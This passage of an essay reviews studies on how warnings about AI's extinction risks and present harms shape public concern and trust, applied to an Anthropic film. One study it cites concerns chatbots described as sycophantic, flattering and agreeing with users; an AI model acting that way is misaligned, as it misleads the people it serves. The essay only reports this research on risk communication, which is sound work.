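*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. The experiments involved about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Throughout, participants worried more about these problems than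 about catastrophe.

The result is more convincing because Hoes doesn't seem to have wanted to defend extinction warnings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* criticises her for calling them "sci-fi doom" when she announced her paper, but accepts the finding. If the finding applies to the film, the cemetery shot probably didn't make viewers forget the line about AI taking almost all of the jobs.

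Longer warnings can change opinions substantially, at least immediately after people read them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it, and found little or no effect. But the views of 97 participants who instead read a "Doomsday" packet shifted substantially. The packet contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. These participants were paid to read closely, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. Viewers of a 90-second advertisement had no such reason to concentrate, and the researchers did not check whether the readers still held their new views a week later.

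*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) found a similar shift in March 2026, after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 respondents answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and a fifth lowered them.

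A World Cup audience contains far more newcomers than experts, but the film may not have swayed them easily. The newcomers at Harvard had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone and heard arguments for the idea, while the film gives none. The survey also had no comparison group, so some attendees may have raised their estimates because they thought the organisers wanted them to.

Worrying people more doesn't necessarily make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because they can't connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommended talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. *The As-If Machine*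 (2026) found that personalised stories can also make distant policy risks feel closer.

On this evidence, the film's line about jobs should have engaged viewers more than the graves. Rows of identical headstones are a very impersonal picture of death. A single named person explaining what they feared losing might have worked better, and Anthropic had recorded many such interviews.

### Trust in whoever gives the warning

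Anthropic presumably also wants people to trust it more. No published experiment appears to have tested whether warning about AI's dangers changes trust in the company giving the warning. The closest studies from 2026 tested warnings to chatbot users and measured trust in the system rather than its maker.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied people looking for health information. The 384 participants who saw an explanation of the risks trusted language models 0.45 standard deviations less than the 116 who didn't, but they were no more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), some participants saw a banner describing the chatbot as sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree with them. Their trust fell by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and they were slightly less keen to use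 the chatbot again, but its advice influenced them about as much as before.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) found that warnings during a conversation made people look harder at particular answers without changing their overall trust in chatbots. Some participants described the warnings as a safety net. The study cautions that people who are used to warnings may take the absence of one as a sign that an answer is sound.

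None of these warnings made people trust the system more on average. Anthropic could still gain a reputation for honesty while making people warier of Claude, just as a patient may trust a pharmacist more for mentioning a drug's side effects but trust the drug a little less.

Research on whether honesty persuades people is mixed. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues had people read an interview with a convicted criminal, who was far more persuasive when he argued for tougher courts than for more lenient ones. People tend to believe a speaker who seems to be arguing against his own interests. But Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people who admit to using AI in their work are trusted less, even when they soften the admission. Schilke explains in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that the benefit of being open may be smaller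 than the penalty for what one reveals.

Anthropic's film would be most persuasive to viewers who think, as Walster's readers did, that the speaker has something to lose. Viewers who already suspect that warnings about AI help to sell it would see no sacrifice in the film, and so no reason to credit the company with honesty.
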